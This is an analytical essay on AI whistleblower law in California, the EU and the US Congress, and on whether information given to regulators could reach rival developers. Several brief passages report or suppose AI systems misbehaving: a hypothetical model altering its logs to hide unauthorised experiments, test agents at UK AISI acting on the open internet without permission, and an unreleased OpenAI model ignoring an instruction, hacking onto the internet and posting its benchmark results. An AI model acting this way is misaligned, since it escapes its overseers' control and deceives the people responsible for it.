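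Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law would not protect people who broke a non-disclosure agreement by reporting from retaliation until August 2026. For about eight months after the tool's launch, the AI Office could offer them only confidentiality.

The tool is still open to more people than the Directive protects. AIWI, an organisation that advises insiders at AI companies, says the Directive protects people whose contracts are governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can apparently use the tool, but the Directive won't stop her employer from dismissing her. The Directive works through national legislation, so an engineer in Dublin has to rely on Irish law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be late in extending their laws to the AI Act.

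### The federal bill

If nobody has broken the law, no federal statute protects private employees who warn that an AI model is dangerous. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, but only from government employees. A CAISI official who tests a model can therefore have protection that the engineer who built it lacks.

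Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close this gap. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is not catastrophic. If an employee discovered that a model could shut down one regional hospital's computers and put ten patients at risk, the federal bill would probably protect her report, but SB 53's danger clause would not.

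The bill also covers security weaknesses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). That would help an employee who warned that her company's weights were easy to steal. Legal 500 reports that whistleblowers would have six years to bring a claim but would receive no reward. It also says the bill protects independent contractors, whereas Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them.

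Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed that later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Attaching it to a bill that Congress nearly always passes gave the proposal its best chance. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November and does not appear to have become law by early December. Congress had not finished the defence bill by then, so the amendment could still pass before the session ends in January.

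Another proposal could give employees new rights but remove others. The Great American AI Act would have established whistleblower protections while displacing state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the legislation would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois on a federal footing. If Congress displaced SB 53's duties to publish and report, California's general whistleblower law would survive, but employees there would have fewer breaches to report under it. The new version Trahan is preparing would keep stricter state laws and so largely avoid this problem.

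### Contractors, journalists and harmless surprises

SB 53's whistleblower section protects employees, a term the act does not extend to contractors. Developers rely heavily on outsiders for the work that reveals dangerous abilities. A biologist hired for two weeks to test a model may learn more about its risks than most of the staff, but the section doesn't protect her if the company ends her contract because she called the attorney general. It doesn't protect an employee of an outside testing laboratory either. Both would probably have protection in the EU if they reported a breach of the AI Act.

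Telling the press first is riskier still. Neither of California's laws lists journalists among the recipients of a protected report, and the federal bill's list does not include the public. Under SB 53, a person who first tells the attorney general and sees no result still gains no right to go to a newspaper.

The EU Directive is broader. It protects people who go public after reporting to the authorities, if the authorities take no appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months but sometimes six. It also protects people who go straight to the public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it properly. People who meet either set of conditions are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, provided they had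 reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

None of these laws protects an employee for revealing a capability merely because the capability is important. A model that proves famous conjectures, or does the work of a hundred programmers, may be neither dangerous nor unlawful. In that case, an employee who reveals it has reported no breach or danger, and the company may treat the disclosure as an ordinary leak. This matters for secrecy because rivals would most like to know that a capability is possible at all, and revealing that often reports no breach or danger.

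### What an agreement can still forbid

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal the company's information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based only on public facts. In 2024 OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

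That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a joint letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from raising concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

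The law has since addressed part of their complaint. Since January 2026, a frontier developer in California may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Contracts also cannot waive the rights given by the EU Directive. Under a 2016 US statute, a person who confidentially reveals a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law, is immune from liability under trade-secret law. This immunity covers contractors, but it does not stop a company from ending their contracts.

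These rules allow reports to officials but leave the rest of the agreement in force. If OpenAI's 2024 terms had included an exception for such reports, they might well have satisfied SB 53. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, but SB 53 doesn't give anyone the right to do that. Outsiders can't easily tell how far companies have changed their terms, because no disclosure law requires a developer to publish its employment contracts.

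AIWI points out that staff in the United States may have a separate route to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Congress and the SEC created this route after the 2008 financial crisis, partly to stop companies from buying silence, and the SEC can pay rewards. The report must concern a breach of securities law, so an employee who believes her company is merely careless would have to show something more, such as that it had misled investors about the danger. That may become easier as developers such as Anthropic seek stock market listings and make formal statements about their risks.

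### Two departures

Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, posted his personal ranking of AI models for programming in February 2025 and included Grok 3, which the company had not yet released. By his account, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. The post revealed very little, since Elon Musk had already talked publicly about the model. No whistleblower statute would have protected De Kraker, then or now, because he was giving the public his opinion of a product's capabilities and did not suggest that anything was dangerous or illegal.

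In the other case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation. Her concerns became public through coverage of the dismissal.

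SB 53's protections had just taken effect, but a product that harms children one at a time does not fit the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident. The company would have had to meet the section's high standard of proof only if she had also reported a breach of the act. California's general law could apply if she had told a manager about something she reasonably believed to be illegal. Neither outsiders nor other employees can tell which account of the dismissal is true, and that uncertainty may discourage employees from reporting concerns more than a clear case of retaliation would.

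### Can hundreds of people keep a secret?

Some people doubt that these rules matter much, because a secret known to hundreds of staff will come out anyway. For example, if 300 people know about a model and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it within six months, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Employees also change jobs and talk to friends at other companies, so a rival may hear of a breakthrough even if nobody meant to blow the whistle.

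But the result depends almost entirely on each employee's chance of revealing the secret, which nobody knows. If that chance is 0.1%, the secret survives with a probability of about 74%. The chance is probably small for most employees, because they own equity that would lose value in a scandal, many believe in the company's work, and the law would protect few of them. Their choices also aren't independent, since an employee who sees colleagues stay silent has more reason to do the same.

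The evidence from 2026 supports the sceptical reply. Many OpenAI employees must have known about at least some of the times the company lost control of its agents, but the public learned the full count only from California's lawsuit. The 2024 open letter had 13 signatories from two companies that employed thousands of people. These cases are only suggestive, because leaks that reached competitors privately would leave no public trace.

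A leak also has to be believed. An anonymous claim that a laboratory has automated most of its research would sound much like the rumours and marketing already common in the industry. Documents would make the claim convincing, but copying them makes the leaker easier to identify and gives the company a stronger case in court. Without them, news of a breakthrough could circulate for months before regulators or rivals fully trusted it.

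### Two engineers who work with model B

Ana and Tom are engineers at the hypothetical Californian company, and both use model B every day. On 10 May 2027, Ana finds that B has altered its logs to hide experiments it ran without permission, and she concludes that B is dangerous.

Her protection depends first on whether her job makes her a covered employee. She probably is one if the company has asked her to check B's logs for misbehaviour, but probably not if her job is to make training faster. A covered employee may tell the attorney general about the danger if she has reasonable cause to believe that B could contribute to a disaster on the scale SB 53 requires. The altered logs suggest that B can evade control, but she would still need some reason to expect deaths or losses of that size.

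A breach of the act would give her a firmer basis for reporting. The company may have skipped a review that its framework requires before extensive internal use, or it may miss a 25 May deadline for an incident report that she believes it owes. She could report either breach to the attorney general even if she were not a covered employee, because California's general law would protect her. A report in early June would reach him before Cal OES received its first summary of B's work on 30 June, and he could then demand the records.

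Ana might also write to the AI Office, which would give the Commission a reason to ask about B, which it now lacks. She could write anonymously, but if the company identified her, the Directive would not protect her because she works under a Californian contract, and SB 53 does not protect reports to the Commission. A colleague in Dublin would be safer. If he had reasonable grounds to believe that the company should have notified the Commission of B, he would probably keep his protection even if the Commission later decided that the Act did not cover B.

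Tom thinks B is safe, but he believes the public should know that a model now does most of a leading laboratory's research, because governments and workers need time to prepare. Since he has no danger or breach to report, neither California's laws nor the Directive would protect him, even if he told the attorney general. If he told a newspaper, the company could dismiss him, sue him for breaking his confidentiality agreement, and claim that B's abilities were a trade secret. Resigning first would not end his duty of confidentiality. He could urge the company to publish, or speak in general terms about automated research without mentioning B.

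Tom's position would change if the company announced that it was not close to automating research. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this might be one. If Tom reasonably believed it was, the company could not lawfully punish him for telling the attorney general what B does, though he still could not tell the newspaper.

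## Whether information given to governments reaches rivals

Every confidential report, government test and employee complaint gives officials information that a developer had kept to itself. A common objection to disclosure duties is that competitors or foreign states may then get this information from the government. Google's reservations about the EU's Code of Practice were a version of it. The objection rests on three premises:

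- a rival would gain something from what the developer hands over;
- the information can get out of official hands;
- the rival could not have got it as soon in another way.

If any of these three conditions fails for a particular document, the risk of a leak is no reason to keep that document from officials. If all three hold, the risk counts against sharing the document, but a legislature still has to weigh it against the benefits. For example, a government that learns early that a model can break into hospital networks may be able to warn the hospitals.

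How a rival would get the information also depends on who the rival is. An American competitor that knowingly used a stolen training recipe could face a lawsuit and perhaps criminal charges, so it would benefit mainly from routes that look lawful, such as a records request or a new employee's experience. A foreign intelligence service has little to fear from American courts, so it can steal the information instead.

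### What a rival would gain

The table ranks what officials may hold, from least to most useful to a rival.

| Information | Official holder | What a rival would learn or get |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a risk assessment | Cal OES | That a model exists, and perhaps one thing it can do |
| Notice of a training run | European Commission | The run's approximate size |
| Incident report | Cal OES; AI Office | Something the model did, and which safeguard failed |
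| Test scores and sample outputs | AI Office; testing institutes | How capable the model is, task by task |
| Technical file | AI Office, on request | Architecture, data sources, main training choices and the reasons for them |
| Source code | European Commission, if it demands access | Working parts of the method |
| Weights | European Commission, if it demands access | The model itself |

The technical file is the strongest reason to think a leak would help a rival. It records which design choices the developer made and why, which could save a competitor months of failed experiments. But it does not give full instructions for building the model, and a rival would still need the computing power and staff to use it. Much of what officials receive is about a model's dangers. A transcript of a model deceiving its supervisors, for example, would help a rival's safety team but do little to help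 anyone build a stronger model.

The ranking does not always hold. A one-line summary could help rivals more than a file of scores if it revealed that a model now does most of a laboratory's research, which they may not have known was possible. A list of unpatched software flaws, or a working way around a model's safeguards, would help criminals immediately, although it would teach a rival nothing about building models.

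### Holding the weights or testing through an interface

Model weights are the most valuable item and also the hardest to steal unnoticed. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 2 terabytes, and copying them out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. A 200-page technical file would take less than a second. An institute that limits or monitors its outgoing network traffic therefore has a fair chance of catching the theft of the weights, but not of the technical file.

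Monitoring for unauthorized data transfers has to be quick. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes AI agents under test that began acting on the open internet without permission on 25 July 2026. AISI's security team detected the agents' unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July. In three days, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry sixteen copies of the hypothetical model. AISI is not publicly known to hold any American developer's weights, and most of its published work requires only access to models through an interface.

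Testing a model through an interface exposes much less than sharing its weights. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, so a thief who steals a tester's password can use the model only until the developer cancels the password, whereas a stolen copy of the weights works indefinitely. Some risk remains because government testers often receive versions with reduced safeguards, which a thief could use for hacking straight away.

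The European Commission can have a developer switch off its logs during an evaluation, which creates an unusual security weakness. If someone else were using an evaluator's account, the developer might not notice, so the Commission would have to do the monitoring itself.

The AI Act's confidentiality rule, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 78*, lets the Commission and other authorities request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission would find it hard to justify demanding a copy of the weights under the necessity standard if evaluators could do the same work on the developer's own machines, which it can also ask to use.

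### Public-records requests

A competitor's simplest way to get a document from a government is to request it, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries on internal use and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. California's constitution allows such a limit only if the legislature makes findings about the interest it protects, and the legislature did so, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

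The exemption applies only to that act. If the attorney general or Cal OES passes an incident report to the legislature, the legislature's copy is subject to a separate open-records law with its own exceptions. A copy passed to a federal agency is subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

Anyone can make a FOIA request, including a competitor or a foreign citizen. Agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from companies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Agencies normally have to notify the company before releasing it, and the company can go to court to stop them. Agencies can also withhold classified information, which would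 include the NSA's benchmark.

Information that an agency produces itself has weaker protection, because courts have generally held that it does not count as obtained from a company. If CAISI runs its own test and records that a model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, the score may fall outside the commercial exemption. CAISI could still argue that the score reveals what the company gave it, or rely on another exemption.

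EU law gives the public a right to request documents from EU institutions, which may refuse in order to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency (EMA) release a drug company's clinical study report, with some redactions, over the company's objection. The company had not explained specifically enough how the release would harm it. An AI developer that marked a whole Model Report "confidential" without such an explanation might also fail to prevent its release.

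### Sharing between governments

A document shared with several authorities can leak from any of them. California's SB 53 requires officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they transmit an incident report or an employee's report, but they may still send it. The law has no provision for forwarding the summaries of internal use.

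The US executive order on advanced AI gives roles to the Treasury, the NSA, the Commerce Department, the cybersecurity agency CISA and several White House offices. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime and must be fired. But the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers, and it does not limit this sharing to the developer whose model was assessed. Officials could probably tell one developer how another's model had performed, though a trade-secret claim might stop them if the score qualifies.

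Both the AI Office and national authorities in the EU may request technical documentation, so copies could end up in any of the 27 member states. Article 78(5) also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and follow any relevant trade agreements, and the other country must have concluded a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Article 78(5) does not limit the kind of information exchanged or require anyone to tell the developer.

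A government without such an arrangement cannot lawfully receive information this way, and the Commission seems unlikely to make one with a state it suspects of stealing technology. The more likely danger is that a friendly regulator with poor security loses what the Commission sent it.

The United States has been reluctant to let foreign testers see new models first, but this is only weak evidence that it fears leaks. According to ITPro, the American official who confirmed the policy to Politico gave a different reason, that "they're American companies".

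### Lawyers, experts and former officials

Some outsiders may lawfully read a regulator's files. If the Commission sends a developer preliminary findings that it broke the AI Act, the developer has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from competitors. For example, if the Commission accuses company X of protecting its weights badly, and has asked company Y how it protects its own to show what was possible, Y's answer would be in the file on X.

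Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, X receives the documents that the findings mention, with Y's secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by X can normally read the whole file without redactions once X has given their names to the Commission. They may not tell X what they read, and may use it only in proceedings on the case. The Commission can make them read some or all of the file on its premises. In exceptional cases, it can refuse access to a document if the likely harm to Y outweighs X's need for the document in its defence.

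The Commission can set a deadline for Y to justify its confidentiality claim document by document, and may treat the information as not confidential if Y fails to do so. A company that hands over documents voluntarily also agrees that this kind of access may follow. That gives a cautious developer some reason to wait for a formal request, which may be a drawback of the Commission's preference for informal dialogue.

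The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that EU law lets companies obstruct regulators merely by asserting that something is confidential, and that the AI Act should distinguish disclosure to the public from confidential disclosure to an authority. He seems to overstate the problem for general-purpose models. Article 78 of the Act restricts what authorities may reveal and how much they may ask for, but it does not give a company a right to refuse a proper request. The implementing regulation also now requires companies to justify confidentiality claims when the Commission asks. Gauci recommends secure facilities where experts can examine algorithms without taking copies away. These would help with leaks as well as obstruction.

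The Commission can dismiss an expert evaluator whose security is inadequate. It checks the expert's contracts with developers before the evaluation, but the regulation has no similar rule for the months afterwards. Outside lawyers and experts hired by an accused company must tell the Commission if they join that company or another firm in the same markets within three years after the investigation ends. They must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. These rules don't forbid them from taking such a job. A similar problem could arise in Illinois from 2028 if one firm audits several developers and its staff see the internal records of all of them.

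Officials can also take information to rivals when they change jobs. UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, who come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and those who came from the industry can return to it. EU officials must keep professional secrets after they leave, and must report any new job they take within two years of leaving. Their institution can forbid the job if it conflicts with the institution's interests. The American criminal statute on trade secrets is worded to cover only current federal employees, so a former CAISI tester is bound mainly by nondisclosure agreements and ordinary trade-secret law.

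Confidentiality duties protect documents well but general understanding poorly. A tester who has watched a model for a month knows which kinds of training seem to work, and a court could not easily separate that knowledge from her skill. But testers seldom see how a developer built a model, so what they learn is usually about its behaviour. Engineers who move directly from one laboratory to another take far more knowledge with them, and such moves are very common.

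### Break-ins at regulators

Drug regulators have held companies' manufacturing secrets for decades, and patent offices normally keep new applications confidential for 18 months. Thieves have sometimes breached these agencies' security, but companies still file with both, partly because they have no choice.

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had reached documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application for their Covid-19 vaccine. BioNTech said that nobody had breached its own systems or Pfizer's, according to BioPharm International's *EMA Launches Investigation into Cyberattack* (2020), so the intruders had taken the files from the regulator alone. NetSec.News' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data* reported that they had also reached documents from Moderna, and that stolen material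 appeared on hacking forums from 31 December. The EMA later said that the leak included internal emails, some of which the attackers had altered in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Press reports in 2021, listed in CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, blamed Russian and Chinese hackers.

The case is strong evidence that information can get out of official hands. It is weaker evidence of commercial harm, because no competitor appears to have made a vaccine from the files, and the visible damage was to public confidence. Someone could damage public confidence in the same way by changing a few lines of an AI developer's risk assessment before publishing it.

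The 2016 breach of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved information that was valuable for only a few hours or days. Companies submit their financial results through the SEC's EDGAR system, and can send a test filing first to check the format. Some put their real, unpublished results in the tests. According to the SEC's (2019) complaint, a Ukrainian hacker extracted these files and passed them to traders, who traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 an announcement.

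The SEC found the intrusion in 2016 but did not learn until August 2017 that it might have enabled illegal trading, according to Tom's Hardware's *SEC*. Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC when it brought the charges and now heads the Super Intelligence Force, said the agency was not immune to such attacks despite its efforts to improve its defences (Insurance Journal, 2019).

Two details are relevant to AI. The companies could have sent dummy figures in their test filings, so part of the loss came from giving the government more than it needed. The thieves also did not have to be competitors to profit. As AI developers move towards stock market listings, a trader could profit from early knowledge of a strong test result or a serious incident, even if no rival laboratory learned anything useful.

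The NSA, which would judge covered frontier models, has lost secrets of its own, although few institutions spend more on guarding them. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the agency, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of May 2017.

The European Commission, which houses the AI Office, suffered a cyberattack while it was collecting developers' answers to its first requests for information. It detected the attack on 22 October 2026, confirmed it four days later, and told the public only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The attackers used a publicly available AI tool that Politico identified as ARTEX, which automates the search for weaknesses in computer systems.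 The Commission told Infosecurity that the attack had targeted "individual systems" (*European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*, 2026). The systems that went offline reportedly included a staff payslip platform and a medical reimbursement system.

On 19 November the Commission said it had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole. On 23 November it warned users of EU Academy, a training website for outsiders, that attackers had taken names and email addresses, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). It would not say whether it had the attack under control. There are no reports that the attackers reached the AI Office's files, and a payroll system is a different target from a store of Model Reports. But the Commission has not published a list of the affected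 systems, and it was still changing its account a month after finding the attack.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a leak of an AI developer's secrets from a regulator or a testing institute. The closest case may be the July incident at UK AISI, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 test attempts, according to AISI's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). The attempts failed and caused no known harm, and AISI has not reported losing any developer's information. However, an agent that can reach the internet from an institute's machines might also be able to send out the data on them.

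The lack of known leaks is only mildly reassuring. Cal OES has received reports for less than a year, and the AI Office could not compel answers until August. A competent spy would leave no public trace, and the SEC took about a year to understand what hackers had taken from it.

### What rivals can get elsewhere

Leaks from developers and their contractors have already occurred. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. According to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's names for earlier models and from details in a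 data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. Members said they used Mythos regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor.

Anthropic had given Mythos to about 40 companies. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people in those companies probably had access and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. UK AISI, which also tested Mythos, has a staff of about 100. Judging by headcount, the commercial preview created more opportunities for a leak than the government test, though this is a crude measure because a government institute may attract better-equipped thieves than a software company does.

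A model can also leak its developer's capability results without any government being involved. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

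The developer always has its own copy of the information, so an official copy adds to an existing risk of theft. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a secret from the developer in a given year and a 2% chance of stealing it from a regulator, and that the two risks are independent. The regulator's copy then raises the total risk from 10% to 1 − (0.9 × 0.98), or 11.8%. If the developer's own risk were 50%, the same copy would add only one percentage point. Nobody knows the real figures, and the calculation leaves out the fact that a regulator holds several companies' secrets, which a single break-in could expose. Even so, a developer with poor security has a weak argument against sharing documents with a well-protected office.

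Whether a disclosure helps a rival depends as much on its timing as on its security. Internal models are often only a few months ahead of public ones, so a secret about capability usually lasts until the next release. The Commission receives a Model Report at about the time customers get the model, when the report's scores are of limited use to a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents shortly before they told the public, so a spy who read those messages would have gained little.

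The assumption that rivals could not learn the information elsewhere holds best for two kinds of information. The first is the methods used to build a model, which the technical file describes and customers can't discover by using the model. The second is the existence and capabilities of models that a company never releases.

### The official copies of model B's secrets

By the end of September 2027, the Commission may have a notice of the training run for the hypothetical company's model B. Cal OES will have the June and September summaries, and perhaps the May report on the altered logs. None of these describes how the company trained B.

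If the company wrote the June summary honestly, a rival that obtained it would learn three months before the release that an unreleased model can carry out long projects without help. The rival would not have learned this by waiting for the release, because the transparency report on the weaker copy need not mention B. All three premises therefore hold for this one-page summary, even though it ranks lowest in the table.

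The added risk from officials talking is small. If 300 employees know about B and each has a 0.1% chance of revealing it within six months, telling ten equally discreet officials at Cal OES would raise the chance of a leak from about 26% to about 27%. A break-in is a separate risk, and a stolen summary would be more convincing than a rumour because the company cannot lawfully mislead Cal OES.

The company can reduce the harm from a theft of the summary by leaving out how much of its research B does, but the few people at Cal OES who are entitled to read the summary would then learn less too. The company has a better option for protecting the weights. If the Commission demanded access to B after the release, the company could offer to let evaluators run it on the company's own servers, and argue that a second copy in Brussels was not strictly necessary.

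## What published capability results tell rivals

Competitors can lawfully learn much from what developers and testing institutes publish. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety framework. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes the company as writing that the model could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Rivals can learn from this that a model can do such hacking and roughly how well, but not how OpenAI trained it.

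### Feasibility, direction and method

News that something can be done is most valuable to a company that doubted it. Suppose a rival is considering a $500 million project that would bring in $1.2 billion if it worked. If the rival puts the chance of success at 30%, its expected revenue is $360 million, less than the project's cost, so it stays out. If a competitor's announcement raises that estimate to 60%, expected revenue rises to $720 million and the rival goes ahead. A rival that already put the chance at 50% would have gone ahead without the announcement, so the news is worth nothing to it.

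In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares the effect of showing rivals that a result is possible to the four-minute mile. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, scoring about 80 to its 90 on an accuracy measure. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several laboratories followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power.

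Neither example isolates the effect of knowing that a result is feasible. The academics also knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer, so some of the models that followed o1 were probably already in development.

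A result can also show a rival where to invest, such as in further training of an existing model. Least often, it reveals a method the rival can copy.

### What each kind of document gives away

A rival learns little from a company's safety framework until the company announces that a model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, as OpenAI did with Astra.

System cards reveal more about direction. One example is Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model matched the larger Fable 5 on many everyday tasks but could not chain software exploits together as Mythos 5 could, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on hacking. A rival could infer that hacking at the level of Mythos 5 takes dedicated training as well as general ability, though this is uncertain because thezvi suspects that model size matters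 too.

UK AISI's reports also contain hints about how to get further gains. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the largest computing budget AISI allowed, so a rival or a criminal could conclude that using more computing power on each attack would bring better results. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model and found it much stronger. "Notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases," it wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

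None of these passages would let a reader build a comparable model. The clearest detail about methods to emerge in 2026 came from press reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that moves some of a model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal computation. According to Rediff, the reports suggested that the technique lowers cost and improves performance. A rival reading them would know to try it, but would still have to work out how to implement it.

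Other kinds of publication reveal far more. An attacker can learn from a security fix where the flaw was. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A system card would create a similar danger if it described an unpatched flaw in detail. OpenAI wrote that Astra had found two unknown flaws, which it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

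### Sixteen days in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI reported that month that the model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to a table by Epoch AI, and UK AISI reported in May that it had also finished the test. Each model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but the equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability, because a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce that score.

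Sixteen days is too short for OpenAI to have trained a new model in response. Ho roughly estimates that a training run takes three months, even for a company that already knows what to do. A three-month run that ended by 23 April had to start by 23 January. Cloutier and colleagues assume, for a different argument, that Mythos finished training in mid-February. If both figures are right, OpenAI started training its model before Anthropic had finished training Mythos.

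OpenAI also had its own reasons to expect such a model. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in hacking since 5 February, and METR's public results implied that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling about every four months. GPT-5.5 also did well on tests other than the famous one. UK AISI has six shorter-format hacking tasks that would each take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within a fixed budget, and the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit. A company rushing to copy one published result would more likely have produced a narrower improvement.

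The weak point in this argument is that a company can improve an existing model faster than it can train a new one. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished the network test in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI may also have heard about Mythos before 7 April. But Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations, so OpenAI couldn't buy access and study it. UK AISI's report also described no technique that OpenAI could have added in two weeks. Parallel work is therefore a much more likely explanation.

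Imitation would leave other traces. Internal records might show that a company had moved staff or computing power to hacking after the announcement. Its model would improve at least one training run later, and the gains might be concentrated in the published task. If the company had trained its model on the other model's answers, the two might write alike. Researchers look for such similarities by comparing the words and phrases that each model overuses, though Ho is unsure how much weight the technique deserves.

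### The lag of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly trail the leading closed models. If they caught up mainly by reading published results, the lag should be shorter in areas where companies and institutes publish a lot, and it should have shrunk after California's law took effect in January 2026. Epoch AI has measured the lag in general ability and in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives separate figures for hacking.

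| Measured by | Ability | Period or models | Average lag or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

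The lag in general ability grew slightly around the time the law took effect, while UK AISI's figure for the lag in hacking fell. Neither change can be attributed to the law, because the large developers were already publishing scores before it. Epoch AI's figures show a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, even though hacking is one of the subjects on which developers and institutes publish most. This is only weak evidence against the idea that rivals catch up mainly by reading published results. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the general lag by almost a factor of two, and correcting for this could erase the difference between the two lags.

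Using the leading models probably helps followers more than reading published results about them. A company can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. One of them, MiniMax, allegedly held at least 10 million exchanges with it. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek needed to transfer much of its R1 model's ability to smaller models. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several times over.

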